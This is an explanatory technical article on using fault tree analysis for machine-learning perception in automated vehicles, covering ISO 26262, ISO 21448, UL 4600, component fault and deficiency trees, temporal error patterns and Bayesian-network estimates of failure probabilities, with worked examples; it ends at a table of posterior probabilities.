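# Fault tree analysis for machine learning components and autonomous vehicles

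## Fault trees and the safety standards for automated driving

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how a particular accident or failure could happen in a system. The analyst starts from the unwanted outcome and works backwards through its possible causes, drawing them as a tree whose branches meet at logic gates. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 for a US Air Force study of the Minuteman missile's launch control system. Boeing began using it for civil aircraft around 1966, and the nuclear and chemical industries adopted it later.

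These industries mostly applied fault tree analysis to equipment that breaks, such as a valve that sticks or a power supply that fails. In automated cars, the perception software turns camera, radar and lidar signals into a list of the objects around the car. It relies on neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule. Such a network can miss a pedestrian even when all the hardware works and the code runs as written. Whether a fault tree can represent that kind of miss depends partly on the tree's logic and partly on the safety standards, which each cover different causes of accidents.

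### How a fault tree works

The top event of a fault tree is the hazard or accident under study. It must be specific enough that one can tell whether it has happened, such as "emergency braking fails" rather than "the car is unsafe". Gates connect the top event to its causes. An OR gate's output occurs if any one of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate's output occurs only if all of them do. The analyst keeps splitting causes until the branches end in basic events, which the tree does not break down further, usually because their failure rates are already available.

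If the inputs to a gate are independent and have probabilities P₁ to Pₙ, the output has the probability

AND gate: P = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₙ)

The OR formula is one minus the probability that none of the inputs occurs. When the input probabilities are small, the result is nearly their sum.

In a simple example, an emergency braking system needs an obstacle warning from either a camera or a radar, and a single brake controller to act on it. On a given trip, the controller fails with probability 0.00001 and each sensor with probability 0.001. Braking fails if the controller fails OR if the camera AND the radar both fail. The AND gate gives 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. The OR gate gives 1 − (1 − 0.00001) × (1 − 0.000001), which is about 0.000011.

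A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, none of which can be left out. This tree has two: {controller fails} and {camera fails, radar fails}. Failure of both the controller and the camera would also stop the braking, but that set is not minimal, because the controller's failure alone is enough. The cut sets are often more useful than the final probability. Here the controller accounts for about ten elevenths of the risk, although it is a hundred times more reliable than either sensor. Adding a third sensor would barely help, whereas halving the controller's failure probability would bring the total down to about 0.000006.

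The calculation assumes that "camera fails" has a definite meaning, that someone knows its probability, that the two sensors fail independently, and that nothing else can prevent the braking. For hardware, decades of failure data and engineering practice support those assumptions.

### ISO 26262 and random hardware failures

ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. It addresses malfunctions, which are failures or behaviours that depart from the design intent. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that this approach assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent.

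Engineers who follow the standard grade each hazardous event on three scales: severity (S0 to S3), exposure, or how often the relevant driving situation occurs (E1 to E4), and controllability, or how hard it is for the driver to prevent harm (C0 to C3). The three grades determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest). If no grade is zero, engineers can find the level by adding the three numbers. A sum of ten means D, nine C, eight B and seven A. A lower sum is labelled QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary quality processes are enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives unintended airbag deployment as an example of ASIL D and a brake light failure as an example of ASIL B.

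The ASIL attaches to a safety goal, such as "the airbag shall not fire without a crash". Fault trees come in when the manufacturer has to show that the hardware meets the goal. The top event is a violation of the goal, and the basic events are failures of hardware parts, each with a rate in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. The tree combines them into a single figure, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures, which is an average rate per hour over the vehicle's operating life. Part 5 of the standard gives target values:

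| ASIL | Target for random hardware failures |
|---|---|
| D | below 10 FIT |
| C | below 100 FIT |
| B | below 100 FIT (recommended) |
| A | none |

A fault tree suits this job because safety hardware is usually monitored. If a processor fails dangerously at 200 FIT and a monitor catches 99% of those failures, only 2 FIT remain. The tree represents this with an AND gate joining "processor fails" and "monitor misses it". A million cars driven for an hour a day accumulate 365 million hours a year, so a fleet exactly at the 10 FIT target would have three or four violations of the safety goal annually.

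The FIT targets cover only random hardware failures, such as a cracked solder joint or a worn-out transistor. A software defect is present in every copy from release and takes effect whenever the same conditions recur, so ISO 26262 treats it as a systematic fault and controls it through requirements on the development process, without assigning it a failure rate. A network that fails to detect a certain kind of pedestrian seems more like a software defect than a hardware failure, and arguably it has no fault at all, since it does what its training made it do. ISO did not write the FIT targets for such errors, though some researchers have applied them to perception.

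### ISO 21448 and hazards without a malfunction

ISO 21448 covers accidents in which nothing malfunctions. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), as the standard is titled, defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the system can do. It may have no effect for years until a triggering condition in the driving scene activates it and the vehicle behaves hazardously.

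For example, a pedestrian in dark clothes might cross the road at dusk carrying a large box. The dusk, the clothes and the box are the triggering condition. The detector was trained on few such figures and gives this one a score too low to report as a person, which is a performance insufficiency. The result is a false negative, a failure to report an object that is present. The car drives on without braking, which is the hazardous behaviour. If the specification did not require the car to recognise people carrying things, it would be insufficient as well.

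Koopman and Widen describe a real crash of this type. A robotaxi was following a long articulated bus. Its sensors detected the rear half of the bus, but its tracking system disregarded that half and followed the front half, and the robotaxi ran into the rear half.

One could draw this chain as a fault tree, with an AND gate over the triggering condition and the insufficiency. A triggering condition comes and goes, so it can have a frequency. An insufficiency fits awkwardly because it is present on every trip from release until somebody retrains the network or changes the design. Partly for this reason, researchers have altered the tree's events to suit neural networks.

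ISO 21448 does not prescribe a method of analysis, but its informative (non-binding) Annex B gives guidance on scenario and system analyses. To find insufficiencies and triggering conditions, the annex adapts top-down cause trees, which are closely related to fault trees, and bottom-up analyses, which trace the effects of a single weakness. It also covers system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which models the system as a set of controllers and looks for control actions that would be unsafe in context.

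Whatever the technique, the aim is to find unknown hazardous scenarios and keep reducing them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Koopman and Widen object that this assumes developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. Analysts who use a fault tree must similarly assume that its list of causes is complete enough.

### A hazard from a component with no ASIL

The two standards can grade the same function very differently. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm show this with a feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways while still supervising the car. A learned perception function helps decide whether the car is inside the feature's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the feature is designed for. In their scenario, the car is on a motorway-like road near a real motorway. The system wrongly places the car on the motorway and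 offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The car then computes a bad trajectory, leaves its lane and hits something.

Under ISO 26262, the paper grades the event S2, E2 and C2. These grades sum to six, which gives a rating of QM (quality management) and no ASIL. The paper also holds the driver responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. Under ISO 21448, the severity and controllability grades stay the same but exposure is not considered, and any hazard with both grades above zero requires an assessment of the residual risk. The function therefore has a SOTIF hazard even though it has no ASIL. The paper's cause tree traces the collision to a latent problem in what the model learned.

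This example shows well how the two sets of rules diverge, but it is weaker evidence of how dangerous such components are, because the paper assumes that the residual risk exceeds the acceptable limit and doesn't measure it. The QM rating also depends on the exposure grade. With S2 and C2, the same table gives ASIL A at E3 and ASIL B at E4, so a manufacturer that thought drivers often pass such parallel roads would have assigned an ASIL. But even an ASIL would have added requirements about malfunctions, and the misplaced car has no malfunction.

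The paper then derives requirements for the function, which give some idea of how hard it is to quantify perception. The function must judge correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also output a confidence score at least five times a second. If each output counts as a classification, a 1% error rate would allow 1,800 false classifications in ten hours, far more than the one that the second limit allows. The paper presents the list only as a proof of concept.

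### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires the developer to produce a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a given use and environment. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of Edge Case Research, which helped develop the standard, describe three layers of a safety case. Claims state what "safe" means, arguments give the reasons for believing the claims, and evidence supplies the data.

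According to UL, the standard has no pass/fail criteria and sets no acceptable level of risk, so it has no equivalent of the 10 FIT target. The developer sets the level and defends it. Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that an independent assessor then checks the safety case, mainly for completeness and traceability, and may work for the same company as the developer.

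Most of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) consists of long lists of "prompt elements", topics that the safety case should address. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that these are graded from mandatory down to recommended, with a separate class for pitfalls. The standard's scope statement requires a hazard log but accepts any reasonable way of identifying hazards. Koopman calls the standard an umbrella framework that can include work under ISO 26262 but does not require it. Neither his account nor the scope statement mentions fault trees, so a team can choose whether to use them.

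Koopman and Widen report that UL 4600 favours summing the risk of the whole vehicle, a highly recommended element of the standard, whereas car makers under ISO 26262 tend to clear hazards one at a time. A fault tree has a single top event, so to sum risk this way a developer would have to combine the results of many trees and check for causes that appear in more than one.

For machine learning, the current edition, published in March 2023 (UL, 2023), covers the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased training data and of misleading sensor data. Its prompt lists are explicitly non-exhaustive, and design teams are expected to extend them. Developers must still address difficult conditions that they exclude from the ODD. If the vehicle is not meant to drive in snow, the safety case must still cover unforecast snow, for instance by arguing that the vehicle can stop in its lane and that this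 will happen rarely enough. Snow would therefore remain a cause to account for in a fault tree.

A fault tree belongs in a safety case as evidence for or against a claim. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) treats fault tree analysis as one of several widely used techniques whose causal reasoning a safety argument can draw on. For example, the small tree above would refute the claim that no single hardware failure disables emergency braking, because the brake controller forms a cut set by itself.

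*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) applies the steps to an autonomous underwater vehicle with a learned component. The researchers began with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a review that applies guide words such as "no" or "late" to each function. They turned its results into chains of events from cause to consequence, then used gates to join the chains into one fault tree per hazard, such as failing to keep a safe distance from underwater assets. For a numerical safety target, they looked to the performance of human divers and remote operators, but noted that a lack of historical data could be an obstacle.

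UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, each tied to a claim in the safety case. If field data cross the threshold, the claim is in doubt. A developer could monitor a fault tree's inputs in the same way. If the example's camera failed on one trip in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, the developer would need to review every claim based on the lower figure.

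Conformance to UL 4600 is voluntary, and companies may treat the standard as guidance. According to ULSE, which publishes the standard, Waymo and Aurora both refer to it in their safety case documents.

### Newer documents and current editions

Two recent ISO documents address topics that the older standards cover only briefly. One of them, ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that contain AI. According to Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm, it sets out one safety lifecycle for the AI system and another for its datasets. This includes traceable links between safety requirements and training data, monitoring in operation, and fresh approval after any change to the system. The specification also calls for a safety analysis of the AI system itself. Abbaspour and colleagues list fault trees among the suitable methods, alongside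 STPA, HAZOP and Bayesian networks (graphs of variables with conditional probabilities), but do not show what a fault tree of a neural network's internals would look like.

ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers the automated driving system as a whole. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) summarises its contribution as system-level design principles, risk criteria, and verification and validation methods. The specification has its own concept of a safety case, which the paper combines with the one in UL 4600.

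As of December 2026, both documents are in their first editions, and UL 4600 is in its third, from 2023. ISO 26262 is still in its second edition, from 2018. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) gave 2027 as the earliest date for the third edition and discussed updates for AI. Some parts of the revision have reached the draft stage. For example, ISO's entry for *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* lists a draft international standard with a stage date of 14 October 2026. ISO 21448 is still in its first edition, from 2022, and ISO began a working-draft study for the second in July 2026.

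## What counts as a failure event in a learned component

A basic event in a fault tree, such as a power supply failing, either happens or does not. An engineer can open the failed power supply and find the burnt part, but when a pedestrian detector misses somebody, there may be no broken part to find. ISO 21448 calls such errors output insufficiencies. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) explains that they include missed objects, "ghost" objects that are not there, and wrong predictions of where a road user will go.

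It is also unclear when a missed detection should count as a failure. A camera delivers many frames a second, so a detector can lose a pedestrian in one frame and find them in the next without endangering anyone. To include the detector in a fault tree, an analyst has to decide what kind of event to record and how long the error must last to count.

### Component fault trees

Marc Zeller of Siemens worked on what sort of event counts as a failure in a learned component, starting from component fault trees, which Bernhard Kaiser, Peter Liggesmeyer and Oliver Mäckel proposed in 2003. Each of these trees belongs to a component, such as a sensor or a controller, rather than to a top event as in an ordinary fault tree. The analyst connects the trees the same way the components are connected, through inports where signals enter and outports where they leave.

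*PANORover* (Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, 2021) describes the parts of a component fault tree. Output failure modes are failures visible at an outport, such as a lost or wrong signal. Input failure modes are failures that arrive from another component. Basic events are failures that start inside the component, and gates connect all of these. A component fault tree can express exactly what a classic fault tree can.

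The advantage is mostly practical. Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Reliability and Safety*, compared classic and component fault trees on two anonymised industrial systems. One was a display that combined GPS data with data from its own sensors. Its classic trees for "all position data lost" and "some position data lost" were identical except for one gate. With component trees, partial loss appeared only in the processing component, so engineers who changed the GPS channel did not have to revisit the partial-loss logic. They could also model the duplicated channel once and copy it, although Höfig and colleagues warn against copying without a separate analysis of common causes.

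In the other system, Höfig and colleagues generated a classic tree from the component trees. It was logically identical to the hand-drawn tree but hard to read, which matters because approval authorities still expect classic trees. They concede that proving either technique better is hard. Tool support is also incomplete. Ansys' *Component Fault Trees (CFT)*, a manual page for the medini analyze software, describes the feature as a beta whose cut set calculations are not yet fully qualified.

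Perhaps the most relevant observation by Höfig and colleagues for learned components is that a team that finds a wrong input would be dangerous can ask the team upstream what could cause it. If a braking team asked this, the perception team would have to account for "pedestrian missed" even if none of its hardware can fail that way.

### Deficiencies and mitigation measures

In 2021 Zeller and colleagues put functional insufficiencies into ordinary component fault trees alongside failures. In 2022 Zeller introduced a separate event type for them, the deficiency, and called the result a Component Fault and Deficiency Tree (CFDT). A deficiency is a functional insufficiency combined with the triggering condition that activates it. A detector that is poor at recognising people carrying boxes always has that insufficiency, but the deficiency occurs only when such a person is crossing the road,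 so it can go into a tree like any failure.

Formally, each component's element is a tuple, a fixed list of sets:

CFDT = (IFM, OFM, B, D, M, G, SubCFDT, C′)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| IFM | input failure modes |
| OFM | output failure modes |
| B | basic events, meaning failures that start inside the component |
| D | deficiencies |
| M | mitigation measures against failures or deficiencies |
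| G | gates |
| SubCFDT | nested elements for subcomponents |
| C′ | directed connections between all of these |

An ordinary component fault tree has no D or M, and C′ extends the tree's connections to include them. A connection can start at a deficiency but cannot end at one, so a deficiency is at the bottom of the tree, like a basic event.

A US patent, *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024), gives a small example. An OR gate joins "internal hardware failure" and "deficiencies of ML algorithm", and an AND gate joins the result to a mitigation measure, "runtime robustness detection". For this logic to work, the "runtime robustness detection" event has to mean that the detection fails to catch the problem.

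The patent also discusses a network that misclassifies a stop sign. A developer could mitigate this deficiency with more training data or a second camera, but the two measures belong in different places in the tree. The second camera acts at the moment of the error, so an AND gate represents it well. More training data makes the error rarer, so it should lower the probability of the deficiency itself. An analyst who drew more training data as an input to an AND gate would be counting a second safeguard that the car does not have.

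In Boolean terms, a deficiency works exactly like a basic event, so the CFDT is a smaller change than its name suggests. It mainly helps analysts keep track of deficiencies. They can list every deficiency, check whether it has a measure against it, and find the minimal cut sets that contain only deficiencies, which are the ways an accident can happen with all the hardware intact.

### The toy rover and the driverless train

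In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* (2023), Zeller applied the method to the PANORover, a self-driving toy vehicle. A person steers it by remote control, but it brakes or slows down automatically when it detects an obstacle. Ultrasonic sensors measure distances, a neural network called YOLO finds pedestrians in the camera images, and a sensor fusion component combines the two.

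Zeller analysed two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop, starting from a model of the rover's architecture in Capella, a systems engineering tool. Zeller added a CFDT element for each physical component, working back from the actuators to the sensors, and used the minimal cut sets to see where mitigation was missing. Zeller found, among other things, that one model could cover both failures and insufficiencies, that different experts could write the elements for different components, and that the level of detail could vary between them. The method's inventor applied it to a toy rover, so the evidence shows that the method is workable but not that it finds hazards other methods miss.

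One open point that Zeller lists is whether analysts should always merge an insufficiency with its triggering condition, since separate elements suit some cases better. For instance, fog can impair a camera and a lidar at the same time. If the analyst merges fog into each sensor's insufficiency separately, the tree shows two unrelated problems unless the analyst notices the link.

Another difficulty is that hazards depend on the scenario. An unintended stop is harmless in an empty car park but dangerous on a motorway. The failures and deficiencies that lead to a hazard can also differ between scenarios. A CFDT can have several top events, but they make the tree more complex.

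Zeller also wrote that there was no approach yet for quantifying deficiencies, and suggested Bayesian networks. The patent states that analysts can assign probabilities to deficiencies and use known algorithms to calculate the probability of the hazard. The two statements are compatible because the calculation is routine once analysts have the probabilities.

Zeller planned to use CFDTs next in safe.trAIn, a German project on driverless regional trains. The trains need a learned component to detect obstacles on the track. But *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025), which presents the project's main results, mentions neither CFDTs nor fault trees. Its safety argument starts from a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate data labels, lack of robustness and data drift. The developers turn each relevant concern into checkable requirements, with numerical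 thresholds where possible, and gather evidence at set stages of development that the requirements are met.

This doesn't show that CFDTs failed on the train, as the project may have used them in work that the paper leaves out. The list covers things that a fault tree handles badly. For example, inaccurate labels are not an event, and it is hard to see which gates would lead from them to a collision. However, a fault tree is designed to link a component's behaviour to a system hazard, which the list may not be able to do. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that it may be impossible to determine how a concern affects the safety of the whole system, so experts have to set thresholds by judgement.

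*Safe.trAIn*, the final report from the German standards body DIN (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025), states that the project could not show that it had mitigated four of the concerns: the gap between synthetic and real data, unreliability in corner cases, uncertainty, and data drift. The project did produce two project-specific standards for AI in rail transport.

### Errors over time

A CFDT does not specify how long a miss must last to count as a deficiency. As a hypothetical example of why this matters, suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and ten misses in a row are dangerous. If misses were independent across frames, the probability of missing the pedestrian in all ten given frames would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero.

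But a pedestrian who is hard to see in one frame usually looks much the same in the next. Suppose that after any miss, the next frame is also a miss with probability 0.9. The probability of ten misses in a row is then 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.4%. The detector misses 1% of frames in both cases, so an analyst can't work out how often the dangerous event occurs from the miss rate per frame alone.

In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) deal with this by changing what the nodes of the tree stand for. Their SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) adds time to the causal chain in ISO 21448. Its central concept is the hazardous error pattern, a set of error sequences defined by a rule such as "at least 19 misses in 150 frames". They define patterns of hazardous vehicle behaviour the same way.

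A pattern either occurs during a manoeuvre or doesn't, so the tree can keep its yes-or-no logic. Earlier extensions of fault trees represented time with special gates, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima represent it in the events.

### Working backwards from a crash

Their method for finding the patterns is MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors). They demonstrate it on an automated speed-control feature, in a scenario where the car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Normally, the car brakes gently at 1 m/s² for 15 seconds and stops 5 metres short. The hazardous behaviour is an unintended braking interruption, during which the car may even accelerate. It then has to brake harder, and it crashes if stopping in time would require more than its maximum of 8 m/s².

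Interruptions can come in any number and at any time, which would give far too many combinations to examine one by one. Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem that a single interruption can always replace several and lead to a worse impact. In one of their examples, two interruptions lasting 4 seconds in total lead to a crash at 6 m/s, but a single one of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same result. They can therefore work out how long the braking must stop, in total, before a crash of a given severity becomes possible:

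| Severity class | Impact speed | Total interruption that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | up to 5.3 m/s | 1.97 to 2.29 s |
| S1 | 5.3 to 7.8 m/s | 2.29 to 2.76 s |
| S2 | 7.8 to 10.3 m/s | 2.76 to 3.57 s |
| S3 | above 10.3 m/s | more than 3.57 s |

The severity classes are conservative because they are based on the car's speed changing by the full impact speed. In a collision between vehicles of equal mass, the change is about half that.

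The 15-second approach has 150 time steps of 0.1 seconds each. A crash is possible only if the braking stops for at least 19 of them.

The next step is to find which errors inside the car would cause such interruptions. In this model, a detector passes objects to a tracker, which follows them over time and passes them to the driving policy, which decides when to brake. The analysis works backwards through these components using weakest preconditions, a concept Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1975 for reasoning about programs. The weakest precondition of an outcome is the least restrictive condition on the input that guarantees it. Programmers normally use it to describe safe inputs, but here the outcome is a hazard, so the weakest precondition is the full set of error sequences that would produce it.

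If the tracker outputs no object, the driving policy treats the road as clear and does not brake. Each time step in which the object is missing from the tracker's output interrupts braking for one step, so the weakest precondition of 19 interrupted steps is 19 steps with the object missing.

The tracker is more complicated because it keeps tracking an object through a short run of missed detections and drops it only after a set number in a row. The effect of 19 missed frames therefore depends on how they are spread out. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use a necessary condition instead of describing every dangerous arrangement. The tracker can fill in misses but never adds any, so if it loses the object for 19 steps, the detector must have missed it in at least 19 frames. The reverse does not hold, because the tracker would fill in 19 scattered misses.

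They draw this step with an implication arrow, which means only that whenever the exact cause occurs, a broader and simpler pattern occurs too, whereas an ordinary arrow in their tree means that one pattern causes another. The broader pattern includes some harmless sequences, but it is easy to count and at least as probable as the hazard. If a developer can show that 19 or more misses in 150 frames are rare enough, the dangerous interruptions must be at least as rare.

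So far the tree is a single chain, but it branches when a component has two inputs that can go wrong. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, a policy brakes too gently because its inputs miss an object or underestimate the car's own speed. They treat the two errors as independent and drop the branch where both occur, as analysts commonly do when the probabilities are small. The probability of hazardous braking is then roughly the sum of the probabilities of the two remaining branches.

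### Turning the pattern into a limit

The backward analysis stops at the detector. Engineers can model a tracker precisely and check its code against the model, but nobody can write down which images would make a neural network miss a car 19 times. Czarnecki and Kuwajima treat the detector as a source of random errors and set a limit on how often the pattern may occur. They conservatively assume that every occurrence of the pattern leads to a crash, which gives

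crash rate in the scenario ≤ P(pattern | scenario) × rate of the scenario

For illustration, suppose the developer accepts one such crash per 100 million kilometres and the car approaches a stationary vehicle once every 10 kilometres. The pattern must then occur in no more than one in ten million approaches.

To check the limit, the developer divides the expected driving conditions into groups, for example by type of vehicle, road layout and weather. The developer then uses tests to estimate how often the pattern occurs in each group, and weights the estimates by how common the groups are on the road. If the total exceeds the limit, the developer can improve the detector, make the later components more tolerant of its errors, or exclude the worst conditions from the operational design domain.

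This procedure departs from ISO 21448, which calls for developers to identify triggering conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that doing so may be neither feasible nor necessary. A detector can miss an object because of the background or a general quality of the scene that nobody can describe, and proving the cause might require a second image that differs only in that respect. Their position conflicts with the CFDT, where the triggering condition is half of the definition of a deficiency. An error rate is enough to show that a detector meets its limit, but a known trigger gives engineers something to fix. Relying on an error rate also depends on test data that cover the conditions on the road, including any that nobody has thought of.

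### A test on a driving system

Czarnecki and Kuwajima compared their predictions with the behavior of WISE-ADS, a complete automated driving system with a lidar-based neural detector, in a detailed simulator. After they adjusted the model to this car and its reaction times, it predicted that up to 7 missed frames would be safe, or 16 if the car had already detected the stationary vehicle, because the tracker would compensate for another 9.

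They then removed the detector's output for 23 to 27 consecutive frames at the worst moment, in 100 simulated runs for each length. The car never crashed at 23 frames, crashed in 17% of runs at 24, and crashed every time at 27. The model was therefore conservative, mainly because it assumed maximum acceleration during an interruption, and the simulated car accelerated less than that. The 500 runs took seven and a half hours on a desktop computer. Random error sequences chosen without a model would probably have required orders of magnitude more runs.

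The proposed requirement for this car limits the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 frames, the longest an uninterrupted approach takes. This threshold comes from the simulation. The model supports tolerating only up to 16 misses, so tolerating 17 to 23 depends on the simulated runs. None of the 100 runs with 23 misses ended in a crash, but the true crash rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. A cautious developer might prefer to allow at most 16 misses.

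Czarnecki and Kuwajima modelled six scenarios in total, including a slower vehicle merging in front and a failure to yield at a junction with stop signs. They checked only the braking interruption model against the simulated car, and left steering errors for future research.

The method also requires components whose outputs people can interpret. In a car that runs mainly on one large network, or on several trained together, the parts exchange internal numerical codes with no agreed meaning, so an engineer cannot define a failure such as "the object is missing" in those codes. The vehicle-level analysis still works, and the engineer could use it to calculate how long braking may be interrupted, but not to trace an interruption to a particular part of the network.

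## Assigning failure probabilities to learned components

To calculate with a fault tree, an analyst needs a probability for every basic event, but Zeller could not supply one for deficiencies. Other researchers have tried assuming failure rates, measuring how often a network errs on different kinds of input, and recording how long a system runs between errors.

### Why a network has no fixed failure rate

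A hardware failure rate describes how parts break over time. If a part fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it has failed after t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

Identical processors fail at different times because of small differences in material and wear. A neural network does not wear out, and its errors, like software defects, are present in every copy. The randomness in its failures comes mostly from the road, which determines what images the network receives.

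A learned component's error rate depends on the mix of scenes it encounters. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night. A fleet that encounters a tenth of its pedestrians at night has an overall miss rate of 0.29%. For a fleet of night taxis that encounters half of them at night, the same detector has a miss rate of 1.05%. If the developer then retrains the network to reduce the misses at night, both the day and night rates can change, and the old test results no longer describe the component.

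The unit is also different. A detector can miss a pedestrian only when one is present, so the natural measure is errors per encounter. To convert this to FIT, an analyst must multiply by the number of encounters per hour, which again depends on where and when the car drives.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW dealt with this for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams without the driver having to watch the road. They argue that ISO 26262 expects developers to resolve every error they find, which doesn't suit perception, where errors are infrequent but never disappear. They estimate a probability per encounter from counted misses. In an illustrative example, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, and the estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. In general, k misses in n encounters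 give

P(miss) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

A sensor with a clean record thus still gets a probability above zero. (Werling and colleagues go on to combine the three sensors, assuming that they err independently.)

By this formula, estimating a failure probability of one in ten million requires about ten million encounters without a miss. Strictly speaking, the count starts again after each retraining.

### Turning a fault tree into a Bayesian network

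Dai and Kantarci (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, assumed failure rates instead of measuring them. They drew a fault tree for collisions and converted it to a Bayesian network, hoping to avoid the tree's assumption that components fail independently.

The conversion is mechanical. Each event in the tree becomes a node with two states, "occurs" and "does not occur". The probability of a basic event becomes the prior probability of its node, meaning its probability before anyone has observed anything. Arrows run from the inputs of each gate to its output, and a conditional probability table replaces the gate:

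| Input A | Input B | Probability of output, AND gate | Probability of output, OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 | 1 |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 |

Every entry is 0 or 1, so the network gives the same probability for the top event as the tree. But it can also work backwards from an accident to its likely causes, using Bayes' theorem:

P(cause | accident) = P(accident | cause) × P(cause) / P(accident)

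In the emergency braking example from the first section, learning that the braking failed raises the probability that the controller failed from 0.001% to 91%, and the probability that the camera failed from 0.1% to 9%. The updated probabilities are called posterior probabilities.

An analyst can also add things that an ordinary tree cannot represent, such as an arrow from fog to both the camera and the lidar, or a weather node with four states. Without such additions, the network contains only information that was already in the tree.

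### A collision tree with random rates

Dai and Kantarci's tree has 29 basic events. The five sensor failures are joined by an AND gate, so they contribute to a collision only if all five occur. Six of the 14 perception events form three pairs that cause a collision only when both events occur, such as low confidence scores and edge case limitations. Each of the remaining 18 events causes a collision by itself.

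Dai and Kantarci used the ASIL B hardware target of 100 FIT as the upper limit on the total collision rate. They assigned rates to the basic events at random under that limit, so the rates are not measurements. Over their chosen 10,000 operating hours, 100 FIT gives a collision probability of 1 − e^(−0.001), or about 0.001. The Bayesian network reproduced this figure, which confirms that the conversion was correct but is not evidence of how often cars crash.

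Their main result is that perception contributes most to the collision risk, with 46.06 FIT. The number of events in each group explains most of this:

| Group | Events that cause a collision alone | Reported FIT | FIT if all 18 events had equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 8 | 46.06 | 44.4 |
| External (weather, road, communication, cyberattack) | 4 | 18.93 | 22.2 |
| Decision-making | 3 | 18.85 | 16.7 |
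| Motion control | 3 | 16.16 | 16.7 |

If they had described perception with four such events instead of eight, equal rates would have given it about 29 FIT. (The paper also prints 40.06 FIT for perception. This seems to be a misprint, since the eight rates in its table add up to 46.06, and only that figure brings the total to 100.)

Dai and Kantarci repeated the procedure ten times and reported 95% confidence intervals. They attributed the wide intervals for the sensors to environmental influences, calibration issues and gradual degradation. But they used no data on these factors to set the rates, so the intervals presumably reflect the random assignment.

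The hardware target also gives some events implausibly low rates. Taken literally, the 4.48 FIT for "weather" means that bad weather occurs once in about 25,000 years of continuous driving, and the 6.46 FIT for failing to detect an object means one miss in 155 million hours. These numbers make sense only as rates of collisions caused by bad weather or a missed object, rather than rates of the weather or the miss itself. Dai acknowledges in a later thesis, *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), that the target was meant for random hardware failures and that the analysis uses it only "notionally" for the whole system.

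Dai and Kantarci present the rates as targets for designers, so the rates don't have to be measurements. But a useful division of 100 FIT would account for what each component can achieve, which a random division can't do.

### Weather and occlusion in an object detector

Dai's thesis adds a second case that uses some real data. The top event is an object detection failure. The detector is PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in lidar data, and Dai ran it on KITTI, a public dataset of driving recordings. The ten basic events include bad weather, occlusion (a blocked view of the object), limits of the sensor fusion algorithm and camera errors.

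This time the Bayesian network does more than copy the tree. Weather has four states, from sunny to foggy, and occlusion has four levels. Dai also added arrows from both to "failure to detect objects", because experts said that they make misses more likely. Dai then set the top event to "true" and calculated the posteriors:

| Event | Prior | Posterior, given a detection failure |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 49.50% | 58.72% |
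| Adverse weather | 37.78% | 45.76% |
| Sensor fusion algorithm limits | 18.02% | 23.89% |
| Existing object missed | 12.81% | 17.30% |
| Non-existent object detected | 6.07% | 7.91% |

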